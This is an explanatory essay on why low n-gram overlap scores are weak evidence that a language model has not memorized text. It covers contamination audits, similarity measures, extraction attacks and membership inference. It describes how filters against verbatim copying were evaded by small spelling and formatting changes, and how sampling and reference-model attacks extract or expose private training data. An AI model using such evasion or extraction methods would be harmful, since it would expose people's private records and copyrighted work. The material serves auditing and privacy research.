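# Why low n-gram overlap is weak evidence that a language model has not memorized a text

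## What overlap scores measure and what memorization means

Memorization in language models means retaining particular training texts, beyond general knowledge of the language and the world. It matters for privacy, copyright and the validity of test results. The most common way to look for it is to count the word sequences that two texts share. An overlap score is any number computed from shared word sequences, shared substrings or another measure of string similarity. A long shared sequence is usually good evidence of memorization, but people also conclude from a low score that the model has not memorized the text.

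*Fine PT-PT Web* (Vinagre, Guerra et al., 2026) provides a typical example. The researchers collected 24.6 million documents from the Portuguese national web archive and tested whether a model trained on them would memorize them. They used AMALIA, a model already trained on a preliminary version of the corpus. They sampled 1,000 documents, shortened each one, gave AMALIA the first half and had it write a continuation as long as the second half. Then they counted how many words, from the start of the continuation, matched the original before the first mismatch. The average was below one word, and over 99% of the samples matched six words or fewer. From this they concluded that "memorization is minimal".

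They also thought so because EuroLLM, the model AMALIA was developed from, scored almost exactly the same on the same documents, and the longest match for both models was 26 words. If the extra training had made AMALIA memorize many documents, one might expect its scores to be higher than EuroLLM's.

But in another experiment in the same paper, AMALIA predicted the next word of documents from the corpus markedly better than EuroLLM did. The extra training had improved AMALIA's predictions on this text without raising the count of matching words. The improvement may reflect only better European Portuguese, so it does not prove that AMALIA memorized any given document, but it does show that the model can change while the count stays the same. The count is also strict, since a continuation with a wrong first word scores zero even if the next fifty words are correct. Finally, the sample of 1,000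 documents is small. If AMALIA had memorized one document in 10,000, or about 2,460 in this corpus, a random sample of that size would include none of them about nine times in ten.

The conclusion may still be correct, but the score would have been much the same in a wide range of cases, including some where the conclusion is false.

### Tokens, weights and memorization

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Fifty tokens are roughly 37 English words, by the rule of thumb in Cooper (2026), *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens or words. "The dog barked at the cat" contains four 3-grams, from "the dog barked" to "at the cat".

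During training, an optimization procedure adjusts the model's weights, which are a large collection of numbers, so that the model predicts the training data better. The trained weights encode a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, give the example of a model that has just processed "The dog barked at the" and assigns a higher probability to "cat" than to "moon". To produce text, a separate decoding procedure picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output. Most deployed systems instead sample from the probabilities, so the same prompt can give different outputs. With either method, a single output shows only a little of what the weights encode.

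When a model has memorized a text, its probabilities concentrate on that text. Lemley and Cooper compare this to a loaded die that lands on three 95% of the time but can still land on other numbers. Researchers cannot yet identify the weights that store a given paragraph, so they infer memorization from the model's outputs and probabilities.

Here, memorization means information about a particular training text, held in the weights, beyond what the model would have learned without that text. This excludes what the model could have produced anyway. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* that many models can count from 1 to 1,000 whether or not that exact string was in their training data. They also imagine a German speaker and an English speaker who both learn a German paragraph by heart. Their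 recitations may be identical, but the German speaker's depends less on memory because they could have guessed much of the paragraph from its grammar and meaning.

The definition of memorization affects experimental results. Ghosh and colleagues trained a model on strings from an artificial language and recorded when it began to memorize three strings that occurred with different frequencies. When they measured only how well the model reproduced each string, it memorized the most frequent one first. When they instead compared the model with one trained without the string, the order reversed, because the frequent string was largely predictable from the rest of the language. Measuring reproduction therefore overstates the memorization of predictable text. It can also understate the memorization of unusual text, such as one person's medical history, because the weights may hold a good deal of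 information about the text before the model can recite any of it.

Several related terms are easy to confuse with memorization. Extraction means getting a model to output memorized training text, exactly or nearly so. Cooper describes memorization as a property of the model and extraction as a property of its outputs, and notes that some memorized text is never output. Membership means that a text was in the training set. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) also counts near-duplicates as members, because changing a comma does not make a text new to the model. Contamination is a type of membership in which the training data contain questions from a benchmark (a standard test for models) or equivalent material. Leakage is the broadest term and covers anything in a model, its outputs or its scores that reveals or depends on particular training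 texts.

If someone has extracted a text from a model, the model had memorized it, and if a model memorized a text, that text was in its training data, at least in some near-identical form. The reverse does not hold, because a model can be trained on a text without memorizing it, and every prompt an auditor tries can fail to extract a text that the model did memorize.

### Two comparisons that share a name

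"Overlap" refers to two different measurements. The Portuguese test compared a model's output with its training text. Benchmark audits usually compare training data with test text, without running a model.

*CHIMERA* (2026), which presents a set of artificially generated questions for training models to reason, contains an example of the second kind. It compares its training questions with those of two difficult science and general-knowledge tests, GPQA-Diamond and HLE. It reports no shared 13-grams with either test, no shared 8-grams with GPQA-Diamond, and an average 8-gram similarity with HLE below one in 100,000. From this it infers that the improvement in test scores was unlikely to come from contamination.

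A model that has memorized a text can still produce output with low n-gram overlap with it, because the prompt did not elicit the text, decoding produced a different continuation, or a filter in the deployed product removed the match. Overlap between a test question and the training data can also be low when the data contains the question in other words. Even high overlap with the training data does not show memorization, since models do not memorize everything in it.

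### What a wrong all-clear costs

An auditor meets these scores in three kinds of work, and a mistaken "no memorization here" does different damage in each.

Overlap scores are sometimes used to check synthetic text released in place of private records. In *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services*, Lin, Nelson and colleagues (2026) published 3,137 artificial social-work notes modelled on the files of a real housing agency. Of the 210,039 distinct 10-grams in the artificial notes, 13 also occurred in the real ones, and they judged all 13 to be boilerplate. Their generator had not trained on the real notes but received redacted examples in its prompts, so the check was for copying from those examples as much as for anything in the weights. They called the check a leakage screen, not a formal guarantee of privacy. This caution is justified because, as they explain, a client's sequence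 of events, services and dates can identify the person even after every name is removed, and that sequence can survive a complete change of wording.

If such an audit is wrong, the harm falls on people who had no say in the release, and nobody can take back a file that others have downloaded. Models trained directly on records can reproduce them. In *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* (2025), researchers planted five invented records in the training data, containing details such as names, addresses and dates of birth. When they trained without formal privacy protection, three of the five reappeared in the synthetic clinical notes. They had repeated each record 100 times, so this was a severe test and is a poor guide to how often a record that occurs once would reappear.

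The second kind of work is checking benchmark scores. *WinoWhat* (2025) defines contamination in the usual way, as exposure to benchmark data during training that inflates the results, and warns that counting shared n-grams can miss rephrased items. If a check misses contamination, people may credit a model with an ability when it has only recalled answers, and then choose models and training methods based on the inflated score. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) states without qualification that a model whose training pool has no benchmark overlap "cannot have memorized the items it is scored on". The paper also reports deleting every row of training data that shared a 13-gram with the benchmarks and training a model again. Any rows the search missed, such as translations or paraphrases of the test questions, stayed in the data. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) notes that translated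 test items can evade simple text-overlap detection and still inflate scores.

The third is copyright. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026), in *TildeOpen LLM*, tested their model for 34 European languages on 965 documents from the last part of its training data. Like the Portuguese group, they prompted the model with the first half of each document. They scored the continuation by the character and word n-grams it shared with the original and by the number of word edits needed to turn it into the original. Average similarity was low. Fifty-one documents scored high enough to deserve a closer look. Most of these were translations and computer code, which are repetitive by nature, and one was an Estonian medical text that occurred several times in the training data. The researchers cite this test as confirming that the risk of verbatim reproduction is low when they discuss the European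 code of practice for AI developers, which asks for safeguards against infringing output.

A developer who wrongly relies on a low overlap score may be distributing infringing material, and an author who accepts the score may give up a good claim. Lemley and Cooper count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright. In November 2025 a Munich court held that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of certain song lyrics, while an English court reached the opposite result for the image generator Stable Diffusion. If the weights themselves can be a copy, then making or downloading the model may infringe even if it never outputs a line of the work, and testing its outputs would not settle the question. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to be more practical and find a copy only where the work is straightforward to extract. Output tests would then be relevant, but their value would depend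 heavily on how hard the tester tried to extract the work.

### How much a clean result should count

The weight of a low overlap score depends on a comparison between two probabilities:

P(low overlap | memorized) ÷ P(low overlap | not memorized)

This is a likelihood ratio, which doctors use to interpret negative test results. *Questioning the "SPIN and SNOUT" rule in clinical testing* sets out the medical form, in which the numerator is one minus the test's sensitivity (the share of real cases it catches) and the denominator is its specificity (the share of non-cases it correctly passes). A ratio of 1 means the result is uninformative. The closer the ratio is to zero, the stronger a negative result is as evidence against memorization. Multiplying the odds of memorization before the test by the ratio gives the odds after it.

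In a hypothetical example, an auditor has 1,000 texts and believes that a model has memorized 30% of them. The auditor can use either of two tests. Each wrongly flags 1% of the texts that the model has not memorized, but one catches 10% of the memorized texts and the other catches 90%.

| | Test that catches 10% | Test that catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized texts that pass as clean (of 300) | 270 | 30 |
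| Other texts that pass as clean (of 700) | 693 | 693 |
| Likelihood ratio of a clean result | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Chance that a clean text is memorized | 28% | about 4% |

With the weaker test, a negative result lowers the auditor's estimate that the text was memorized only from 30% to 28%. Reducing false alarms would not help, since even with none the likelihood ratio would be 0.90. A positive result is more useful. The test flags 30 memorized texts and 7 others, so about four in five flagged texts are memorized. A method can therefore deserve its reputation for finding memorization even though it is nearly worthless for ruling it out.

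The strength of this evidence therefore depends on the test's sensitivity, which reports of low overlap seldom state. Vinagre and colleagues do not say how often their count would catch a document known to be memorized, and Bergmanis and colleagues do not say this for their similarity scores. Measurements from other models suggest that sensitivity can be low. Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B, a model with a public training corpus, the openings of Wikipedia passages from that corpus. With greedy decoding, it reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly in 0.74% of cases. They then measured the probability the model gave to each true continuation, using passages written after its training ended to set the threshold for memorization. This method found memorization in 2.64% of the training passages, beyond the false alarms. Greedy matching had therefore caught just over a quarter of the memorized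 passages, and probably less, because Cooper and colleagues regard their own figure as a lower bound. If an auditor initially puts the probability of memorization at 30%, a low score from a test with that sensitivity and hardly any false alarms only reduces it to about 24%.

Prompting a model many times does not necessarily reveal all the text it has memorized. Cooper and colleagues calculated that 100,000 attempts per passage would reliably extract 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word from Llama 3.1 70B, but they found evidence of memorization for 68.5% of the book.

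They also write that a failure to pass their threshold is not evidence against memorization. This is a slight overstatement, since a negative result from any test that sometimes detects memorization is some evidence against it. Without knowing the test's sensitivity, though, nobody can say how strong that evidence is, so it is prudent to treat it as weak.

Sensitivity also varies with the kind of copy. A score that catches most exact repetitions may catch no translations, so a single sensitivity figure can mislead. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) tested whether models trained on translated test questions would reproduce the original answer choices. These contaminated models matched fewer n-grams than the clean model did. For an auditor who suspects translated questions, this result seems to make a low score a faint sign of contamination.

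Two kinds of test improve on comparing a model's output with a text. Attacks such as extraction and membership inference look for traces of the text by using many prompts or the probabilities the model assigns, so they can find memorization that an ordinary prompt would miss. Counterfactual tests compare how a model behaves with and without the text in its training data. They come closest to the definition of memorization and do not require the model to repeat any phrase.

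## Computing an overlap score and the copies it misses

An overlap score's sensitivity depends largely on choices researchers make before they compare any texts. They normalize the text, split it into units, choose the length n, search for matches, set a threshold and combine the matches into one figure. Any of these steps can hide a copy or create a false match.

### From text to score

Normalizing text before comparing it removes differences that should not count, such as an added comma that could otherwise break a match. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, describes lowercasing the text and ignoring punctuation. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes deleting all spaces and symbols. Too much normalization can make different texts identical. For example, "12 + 3" and "1 × 23" both become "123" when spaces and symbols are deleted.

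The units of an n-gram can be characters, words or tokens. GPT-3's 13-grams were runs of words, while *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) counted tokens. Thirteen English words are about 18 tokens, so GPT-3's 13-grams were more than twice as long as an 8-token n-gram.

The simplest search looks for exact occurrences of each n-gram in the training data, but some audits tolerate small differences. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) presents a tool that also accepts ten-token sequences that are similar but not identical. Exact matching flagged 338 of 2,564 benchmark items, and the softer search added 36. Exact matching therefore found about 90% of the 374 flagged items, and its true sensitivity is lower if both searches missed some contaminated items.

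The same text can be labelled contaminated or clean depending on the threshold and how matches are aggregated. Suppose a 50-token question shares one 8-gram with the training data. GPT-3's researchers counted an item as contaminated if it had a single match, so by their rule this question is contaminated. But the question contains 43 8-grams, so only 2% of its n-grams match, and only 16% of its tokens lie inside a match. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which searches for 50-character strings, labels an item clean if less than 20% of its strings match and dirty if at least 80% do. A similar cut-off applied to either percentage would label this question clean.

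High cut-offs are even riskier when researchers apply them to training documents. *Infini-gram* (2024) removed a document only if at least 80% of its 13-grams occurred in the test data. That rule keeps a long web page that contains one complete test question among much other text.

Averaging over a whole dataset can also hide a complete copy. The artificial social-work notes in the previous section had about 67 distinct 10-grams per note. Copying one real note of that length in full would have raised the overlap rate by only about 0.03 percentage points.

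### Thresholds that developers have published

Developers of well-known models have used quite different rules to check benchmarks against training data.

| Model | Year | Length of match | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 8-grams | Report the share of the test set's 8-grams found in the training data |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | Usually 8 to 13 words | One match is enough |
| PaLM | 2022 | 8-grams | More than 70% of an item's n-grams match |
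| GPT-4 | 2023 | 50 characters | Any of three randomly chosen strings matches |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | At least 10 to 50 tokens | Grade items by the share of tokens inside a match, with cut-offs at 20% and 80% |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | 8 tokens | Use a different cut-off for each benchmark |

*A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the details for GPT-2, and Singh and colleagues give those for PaLM, a Google model.

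The GPT-3 paper gives the fullest reasons for its choice of n. For each benchmark, the researchers set n to the 5th percentile of item length, with a minimum of 8 on most tasks because shorter sequences produced spurious matches, and a maximum of 13 for "performance reasons", presumably to limit computation. The 13 that many later audits adopted was therefore a practical ceiling and was not based on any measurement of how much text a model must share with a source before one should suspect memorization.

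The researchers also used 13-grams to clean the training data before training. They skipped any 13-gram that matched more than ten training documents, since most of these were legal boilerplate or common cultural phrases. A bug made the cleaning fail on long documents such as books, and retraining the model would have cost too much.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives no reason for choosing 50 characters. It acknowledges that a small difference between the test item and the training text can cause a false negative. Sampling only three strings adds to the risk. Suppose a question is 1,000 characters long and the training data contain exactly half of it, in one block. A random 50-character string falls entirely inside that block about 47% of the time, so all three strings miss it about 15% of the time.

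Meta's researchers worried more about chance matches. In *Llama 2* (2023) they repeated the analysis with minimum lengths from 10 to 50 tokens, and reported the longest at which a benchmark still seemed to benefit from contamination. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) returns to 8-grams. The best evidence for this length comes from Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked at Meta. They compared lengths of 8, 10, 13 and 20 tokens on 13 benchmarks and seven models, and found that lengths above 8 missed contamination that appeared to raise scores. Ignoring sequences that occur only a few times in the training data also missed such contamination. But 8 was the shortest length they tried, so their results do not show that it is the best.

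No single n-gram length suits every dataset. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) notes that an 8-gram threshold is impractical for texts of fewer than eight words. Many developers also publish no overlap figures. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found enough public information to judge the overlap for only nine of the 30 models they examined.

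### Other measures of similarity

These audits mostly use exact substring matching or n-gram containment. Exact substring matching asks whether a string of a given length occurs in both texts, or how long the longest shared string is. N-gram containment is the share of one text's n-grams that also occur in another text or corpus. For a text of m tokens,

containment = number of its n-grams found in the other text ÷ (m − n + 1)

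Jaccard similarity instead treats each text as a set of n-grams, and divides the number in both sets by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

The difference matters when the texts have very different lengths. If a 100,000-token book contains a 50-token passage word for word, 100% of the passage's 13-grams are in the book, but the Jaccard similarity of the two texts is about 0.04%.

Computing Jaccard similarity for millions of documents is slow, so engineers often estimate it with MinHash. A hash function turns each n-gram into a number that looks random, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each document. The probability that two documents have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity. The program repeats this with a few hundred hash functions and uses the fraction that produce a match as its estimate. MinHash is good at finding near-duplicate documents,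 but it will usually miss a copied paragraph inside a book.

Three other measures come from the evaluation of machine translation and summaries, and from spelling correction. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. It divides the length of this sequence by the length of each text and combines the two ratios. BLEU is the geometric mean of the shares of an output's 1-, 2-, 3- and 4-grams that occur in the reference text, lowered if the output is too short. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) divide this distance by the length of the longer text. Subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity score.

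### How few changes remove every match

A passage of 50 tokens, a common length in extraction studies, contains 50 − 13 + 1 = 38 overlapping 13-grams. Changing tokens 13, 26 and 39 leaves unbroken runs of 12, 12, 12 and 11 tokens, so none of the original 13-grams remain, although 94% of the tokens are intact. The passage also contains 43 overlapping 8-grams. Changing every eighth token, six in all, removes all of them and leaves 88% of the tokens intact.

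Changing L ÷ n tokens, rounded down, is enough to remove every shared n-gram from a passage of L tokens. About one token in n has to change, so a larger n makes it easier to hide a copy.

The other measures respond differently. The table shows the score each would give to three altered copies of a 50-token passage, assuming no token occurs twice and every substitute is new to the passage. The last column is for a copy with the same wording but with the second half placed before the first.

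| Measure | 3 tokens changed | 6 tokens changed | Halves swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest shared run | 12 tokens | 7 tokens | 25 tokens |
| 13-gram containment | 0 | 0 | 0.68 |
| 8-gram containment | 0.44 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Jaccard similarity of 8-grams | 0.28 | 0 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| BLEU | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Edit similarity | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0 |

When a few scattered words change, long n-gram overlap falls, but ROUGE-L and edit similarity remain high. Those two scores fall when blocks of text move. Swapping the two halves of a passage gives an edit similarity of zero, the same as for an unrelated passage, even though every word is copied. An auditor will therefore find more copies by using both an n-gram score and an edit-based score than by using either alone.

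Finer reordering can make both measures miss a copy. If someone cuts the passage into ten pieces of five tokens and reverses the order of the pieces, no 8-gram survives and ROUGE-L falls to 0.10. A personal record could easily be missed this way if its fields appear in a different order, such as the address before the date of birth.

Translation and paraphrase change the words. "The dog barked at the cat" and its German version, "Der Hund bellte die Katze an", have no word in common. Zhang and colleagues list translations, summaries and paraphrases among the kinds of overlap that n-gram analysis fails to catch. A paraphrase can also reveal private information. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a confidential note reading "Product launch in Q2, 2025". A model that outputs "Q2 2025 release" has revealed the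 plan, but the two texts share only the date.

A single fact may be too short to match. If a model answers a question with someone's private phone number, the answer may be only one word long and so contain no 8-gram. The score will still be zero if the model surrounds the number with 300 words of text that isn't copied. Low overlap is therefore almost no evidence of safety for secrets of this kind, and the auditor has to search for the number itself.

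### A filter that blocked verbatim copying

In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models* (2022), Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues tested what happens when a system is designed to prevent long exact matches. They used GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. The models were trained on the Pile, a public collection of about 825 gigabytes of text, so the researchers could check outputs against the training data.

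Before the model added a token, their filter checked whether that token would complete a 10-gram from the training data. If so, the filter ruled it out and the model used another token. To save memory, the researchers stored only 10-grams that occurred at least ten times in the Pile, which reduced the filter from 40.5 to 1.6 gigabytes.

The researchers tested the models on 30,000 strings from the training data, some of which occurred there far more often than others. They gave the models the first 50 tokens of each string and had them write the next 50 with greedy decoding. They counted an output as a near-copy if its BLEU score against the true continuation was above 0.75, a threshold they had picked by reading examples. All the outputs they examined above it were clearly memorized, as were some below it, though they warned that the threshold could produce errors in either direction.

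The filter was nearly perfect at preventing verbatim reproduction. The largest model reproduced more than 12,000 texts word for word without the filter and only four with it. Each of those four occurred fewer than ten times in the training data, so the filter did not contain them.

Many outputs were still close copies. When the filter blocked a token, the model often wrote a misspelling, different punctuation or a substitute such as "&" for "and", then went back to the memorized text. In a sample of 6,000 outputs, most needed fewer than five changes in 50 tokens to pass the filter. Some of these were probably not copies in the first place, so the figure does not measure how often the model made near-copies.

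To get past a 10-gram filter when the prompt is copied from the training data, the model must change the first token it writes and every tenth token after that, or five tokens in a 50-token output. The other 90% can match the original. If BLEU is computed on those same tokens, the score is 0.76, barely above the threshold for a near-copy. With one or two more changes, the copy could fall below the threshold and count as new text, even though a reader would recognize it at once.

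The filter reduced copying. Similarity fell most where it had been highest, and the average BLEU score stayed near 0.6 for models of every size. But in 0.16% of cases, the filtered output was noticeably closer to the original than the unfiltered output was. The researchers also found that counting only verbatim copies underestimated memorization even without the filter. In the worst case, including near-copies doubled the amount of memorized text.

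GitHub's commercial coding assistant, Copilot, had an optional filter that blocked suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code. The filter stopped Copilot from reproducing a famous function from the video game *Quake*, but superficial changes to the style of the request got around it. Sometimes Copilot's output passed the filter even without such changes, because its capitalization or spacing differed from the public code.

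Ippolito and colleagues then tested whether the same trick works on other models. They gave a version of GPT-3 the opening words of 42 open-source licenses, and it continued 30 of them almost exactly. When they changed only the formatting of the openings, it still continued 25 under each of two changes and 13 under a third. The copies followed the new formatting, so a filter looking for exact matches could miss them.

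The paper also includes a test on Pythia, a family of models from 2023. Pythia produced more near-copies than GPT-Neo, and the filter worked slightly less well on it. Removing matches from the training data has a similar limitation. When Liu and colleagues deleted exact copies of memorized sequences and retrained their model, it still completed about 40% of those sequences.

### Matches in texts the model has not seen

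Shorter n-grams would catch more of these copies, but they would also flag more text that wasn't copied. Even the 10-gram filter blocked some harmless phrases: about 89% of the reference summaries in one set of American legislation contained at least one blocked 10-gram, often the name of a law. GPT-Neo's tokenizer is built for English and splits words in other languages into more pieces, so ten tokens cover less text in Russian than in English. In one dataset, the filter would have blocked 43% of the 10-grams in the Russian version and 5% in the English one.

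Benchmark audits produce false alarms for similar reasons. *SRPO* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, reports three hits from an 8-gram audit of the MATH-500 benchmark, all of them common phrases such as "find the value of x such that". Checking three hits by hand is easy, but a larger audit may produce thousands. Zhang and colleagues found matches between benchmarks and the Pile that consisted of the alphabet, e-mail headers and the stock wording of law-school admission questions.

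Some matches are real but irrelevant. More than nine in ten items in DROP, a reading test, shared an n-gram with GPT-3's training data. When the researchers checked the matching documents, they found the passages but none of the questions or answers. Since the test supplies the passage anyway, having seen it before gives the model little advantage. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that 8-gram overlap was so high on several benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, that the researchers could not get a good estimate of its effect on scores.

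Duan and colleagues measured how much overlap occurs without copying. They took documents from the Pile's test set, which its creators had kept out of the training set, and removed further duplicates. They cut each document to at most 200 words and calculated the share of its 7-word sequences that appeared in the training set.

| Source of the held-out documents | Average share of 7-grams found in the training set |
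|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 32.5% |
| ArXiv (scientific papers) | 39.3% |
| PubMed Central (medical papers) | 41.0% |
| FreeLaw (legal texts) | 62.3% |
| DM Mathematics (exercises) | 72.8% |
| GitHub (computer code) | 76.9% |

The paper elsewhere gives the Wikipedia figure as 39.3%, but either number supports the same conclusion. A 200-word document has 194 7-grams, so even at the lower figure about 63 of them would occur in the training data. If one match were enough, as in the GPT-3 audit, almost any such document would count as contaminated. The matches can come from many unrelated documents, so a text can in principle have all its 7-grams in the training data without being there itself.

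The expected overlap also depends on a text's age. Wikipedia articles from August 2023 or later shared an average of 13.9% of their 7-grams with the Pile's copy of Wikipedia, which was made years earlier. Newer articles mention new people and events, so they share fewer phrases with older text.

Given these figures, a 7-gram score is hard to interpret without knowing the kind of text. A score of 35% is ordinary for a Wikipedia article the model has never seen and low for unseen computer code, but it might deserve a closer look for a recent news story. An auditor who lowers n to catch altered copies therefore needs a separate baseline for each kind of text. Even with these baselines, no choice of n will catch a translation or a leaked phone number.

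## Testing a model by extraction and membership inference

An n-gram overlap score can only detect copies that appear in the model's output, whatever the value of n. Extraction attacks are designed to elicit more of these copies, while membership inference can be done without the model producing any.

### Extraction, step by step

Auditors usually test for extraction the way Ippolito and colleagues did on GPT-Neo. The auditor splits a training text into a prefix and a suffix, gives the model the prefix and compares its greedy continuation with the true suffix. If the two match exactly, researchers call the text "discoverably extractable". In most studies, the auditor makes a single attempt.

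The Portuguese test of AMALIA was an extraction test of this kind, with longer texts and a count of matching words. Researchers usually score extraction by exact matching or another overlap measure, so the test misses whatever the measure misses. In a good extraction test, the auditor tries many prompts and samples and, as a control, runs the same procedure on texts that were not in the model's training data to find out how many matches arise by chance.

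### From one attempt to a thousand

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, replaced the yes-or-no answer with a probability. If the model writes the exact suffix with probability p in one attempt, the probability that it does so at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose the suffix has 50 tokens. The model gives the first token a probability of 30% but gives another token 40%. If the first token is correct, the model gives each of the remaining 49 a probability of 91%. Greedy decoding always picks the wrong first token, so it never produces the suffix, and its output may share no long n-gram with the suffix. A single random sample reproduces the suffix with probability 0.30 × 0.91^49, or about 0.3%. In 1,000 samples, the suffix appears at least once with probability 1 − 0.997^1000, or about 95%.

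The auditor can calculate p without drawing the thousand samples. A single pass of the model over the text gives the probability of each true token, and p is the product of these probabilities. But this requires access to the token probabilities, which many commercial products do not provide.

In a real example, Hayes and colleagues gave Pythia 12B the first 50 tokens of a training text. Greedy decoding reproduced the next 36 tokens, then diverged because the model rated the true token only the second most likely. With sampling from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole suffix, so an attacker would need about six attempts on average. An n-gram score would have detected this near miss because 36 consecutive tokens matched, but it would miss the hypothetical example, where the output diverges at the first token.

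The researchers then tested 10,000 e-mails from the Enron collection, which is part of the Pile. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from Pythia 2.8B. With enough samples, the figure rose to 9.04%, about seven times the greedy rate. Greedy decoding also ranked two models wrongly, extracting more from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B, although sampling extracted more from GPT-Neo at every number of attempts. The greedy figure can also overstate the risk from a user who makes only a few attempts. If an e-mail counts as extracted only when it has at least an even chance of appearing in the samples, sampling from Pythia 2.8B needed more than 17 attempts to match the greedy rate.

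A model might write almost anything if sampled often enough, so Hayes and colleagues repeated the measurement on 10,000 e-mails from another collection, which Pythia had not trained on. Given 500,000 attempts, 4.4% of the Enron e-mails had at least a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 0.3% of the unseen ones. The control is imperfect because the two collections differ in content, but the gap is probably too large for that difference alone to explain.

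*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) applied the same calculation to whole books, counting a passage as extracted if the model's probability of generating it in one attempt reached a set minimum. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, extended the calculation to diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill in the tokens over several steps. These models were more likely to reproduce a training text verbatim when they filled in fewer tokens per step, so a decoding setting unrelated to the training data can change the result.

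### Scoring membership

Membership inference asks whether a particular text was in the training data. The simplest attack uses the probability that the model gives the text, but some texts are easy for any model to predict. A better attack subtracts the score of a reference model, which should not have trained on the text:

score = log P(text | trained model) − log P(text | reference model)

The table gives invented figures for two texts of 40 tokens each. The logarithms are natural, and a number closer to zero means the text is more probable.

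| Text | Trained model | Reference model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard contract clause | −20 | −21 | 1 |
| Note about a patient | −80 | −95 | 15 |

An attack that used only the trained model would pick the contract clause. But the reference model gives the clause almost as high a probability, so the clause is probably just predictable. The patient's note is a better candidate. Its score of 15 means the trained model gives it about 3.3 million times the probability that the reference model does. Over the note's 40 tokens, the average probability per token is about 9% under the reference model and about 14% under the trained model.

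Extraction would not find the note. The trained model writes it in one attempt with probability e^−80, or about 2 in 10^35, so the overlap would stay low however long the auditor kept sampling. Low overlap and real leakage can therefore occur together when a text starts out so improbable that the model still never writes it, even after training has greatly raised its probability.

It is hard to find a suitable reference model, which should have trained on similar texts but not on the one in question. Duan and colleagues found that most of the reference models they tried worked poorly, and noted that developers who collect web data independently still end up with many of the same documents. If the reference model had also trained on the patient's note, the score would shrink towards zero.

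The problem is easier after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialized dataset, because the model from before fine-tuning can serve as the reference. *JUMP* (Jun and No, 2026) attacked two fine-tuned diffusion language models this way. It measured success by AUC, the chance that an attack scores a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The attack's average AUC was 0.902 on one model and 0.942 on the other, but it fell to 0.609 and 0.638 without the reference model.

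Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, improved the score by using only the positions where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong. Where the top prediction is right, the reference model usually gives the true token a high probability too, so comparing the two models reveals little. At the positions they kept, they measured how much each true token's log probability changed relative to the reference model, then divided the sum of the increases by the sum of the decreases. If four such tokens changed by +0.8, +0.5, +0.3 and −0.2, the score would be 1.6 ÷ 0.2 = 8.

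This attack uses only positions where greedy decoding would produce a different word from the original. The best evidence of training therefore came from places where comparing the model's output with the text would find no match.

### Why false positives matter

Like average accuracy, AUC can hide how well an attack works on the people most exposed. Suppose an attack identifies 5% of members with certainty and guesses about everyone else. Its AUC is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525, barely above the 0.5 of random guessing, even though it exposes one member in twenty. Another attack might have an AUC of 0.7 without identifying any member with certainty. Researchers therefore also report the true-positive rate (the share of members an attack correctly flags) at a low false-positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly flags).

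Even a very high AUC leaves room for many errors. When Ilić and colleagues attacked GPT-2 after fine-tuning it on Wikipedia text, they reached an AUC of 0.98. They caught 66.3% of the members at a false-positive rate of 1%, but only 14.0% at a rate of 0.1%. If an auditor had 10,000 documents, 100 of which were in the training data, the attack at the 1% setting would flag about 66 members and 99 non-members, so most of the flagged documents would not have been in the training data. At the 0.1% setting, it would flag about 14 members and 10 non-members. Someone bringing a lawsuit over one document would need the stricter setting, at which the attack misses most members.

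### Attacks on pretraining data

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model typically goes through a huge collection of text about once. Membership inference attacks on pretraining data have mostly done little better than guessing. Duan and colleagues tried five attacks on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, and the AUC stayed below 0.6 on every kind of text except code. They attributed this to the size of the training data, the small number of passes and the many phrases that members and non-members share. More passes over the data made the attacks more successful.

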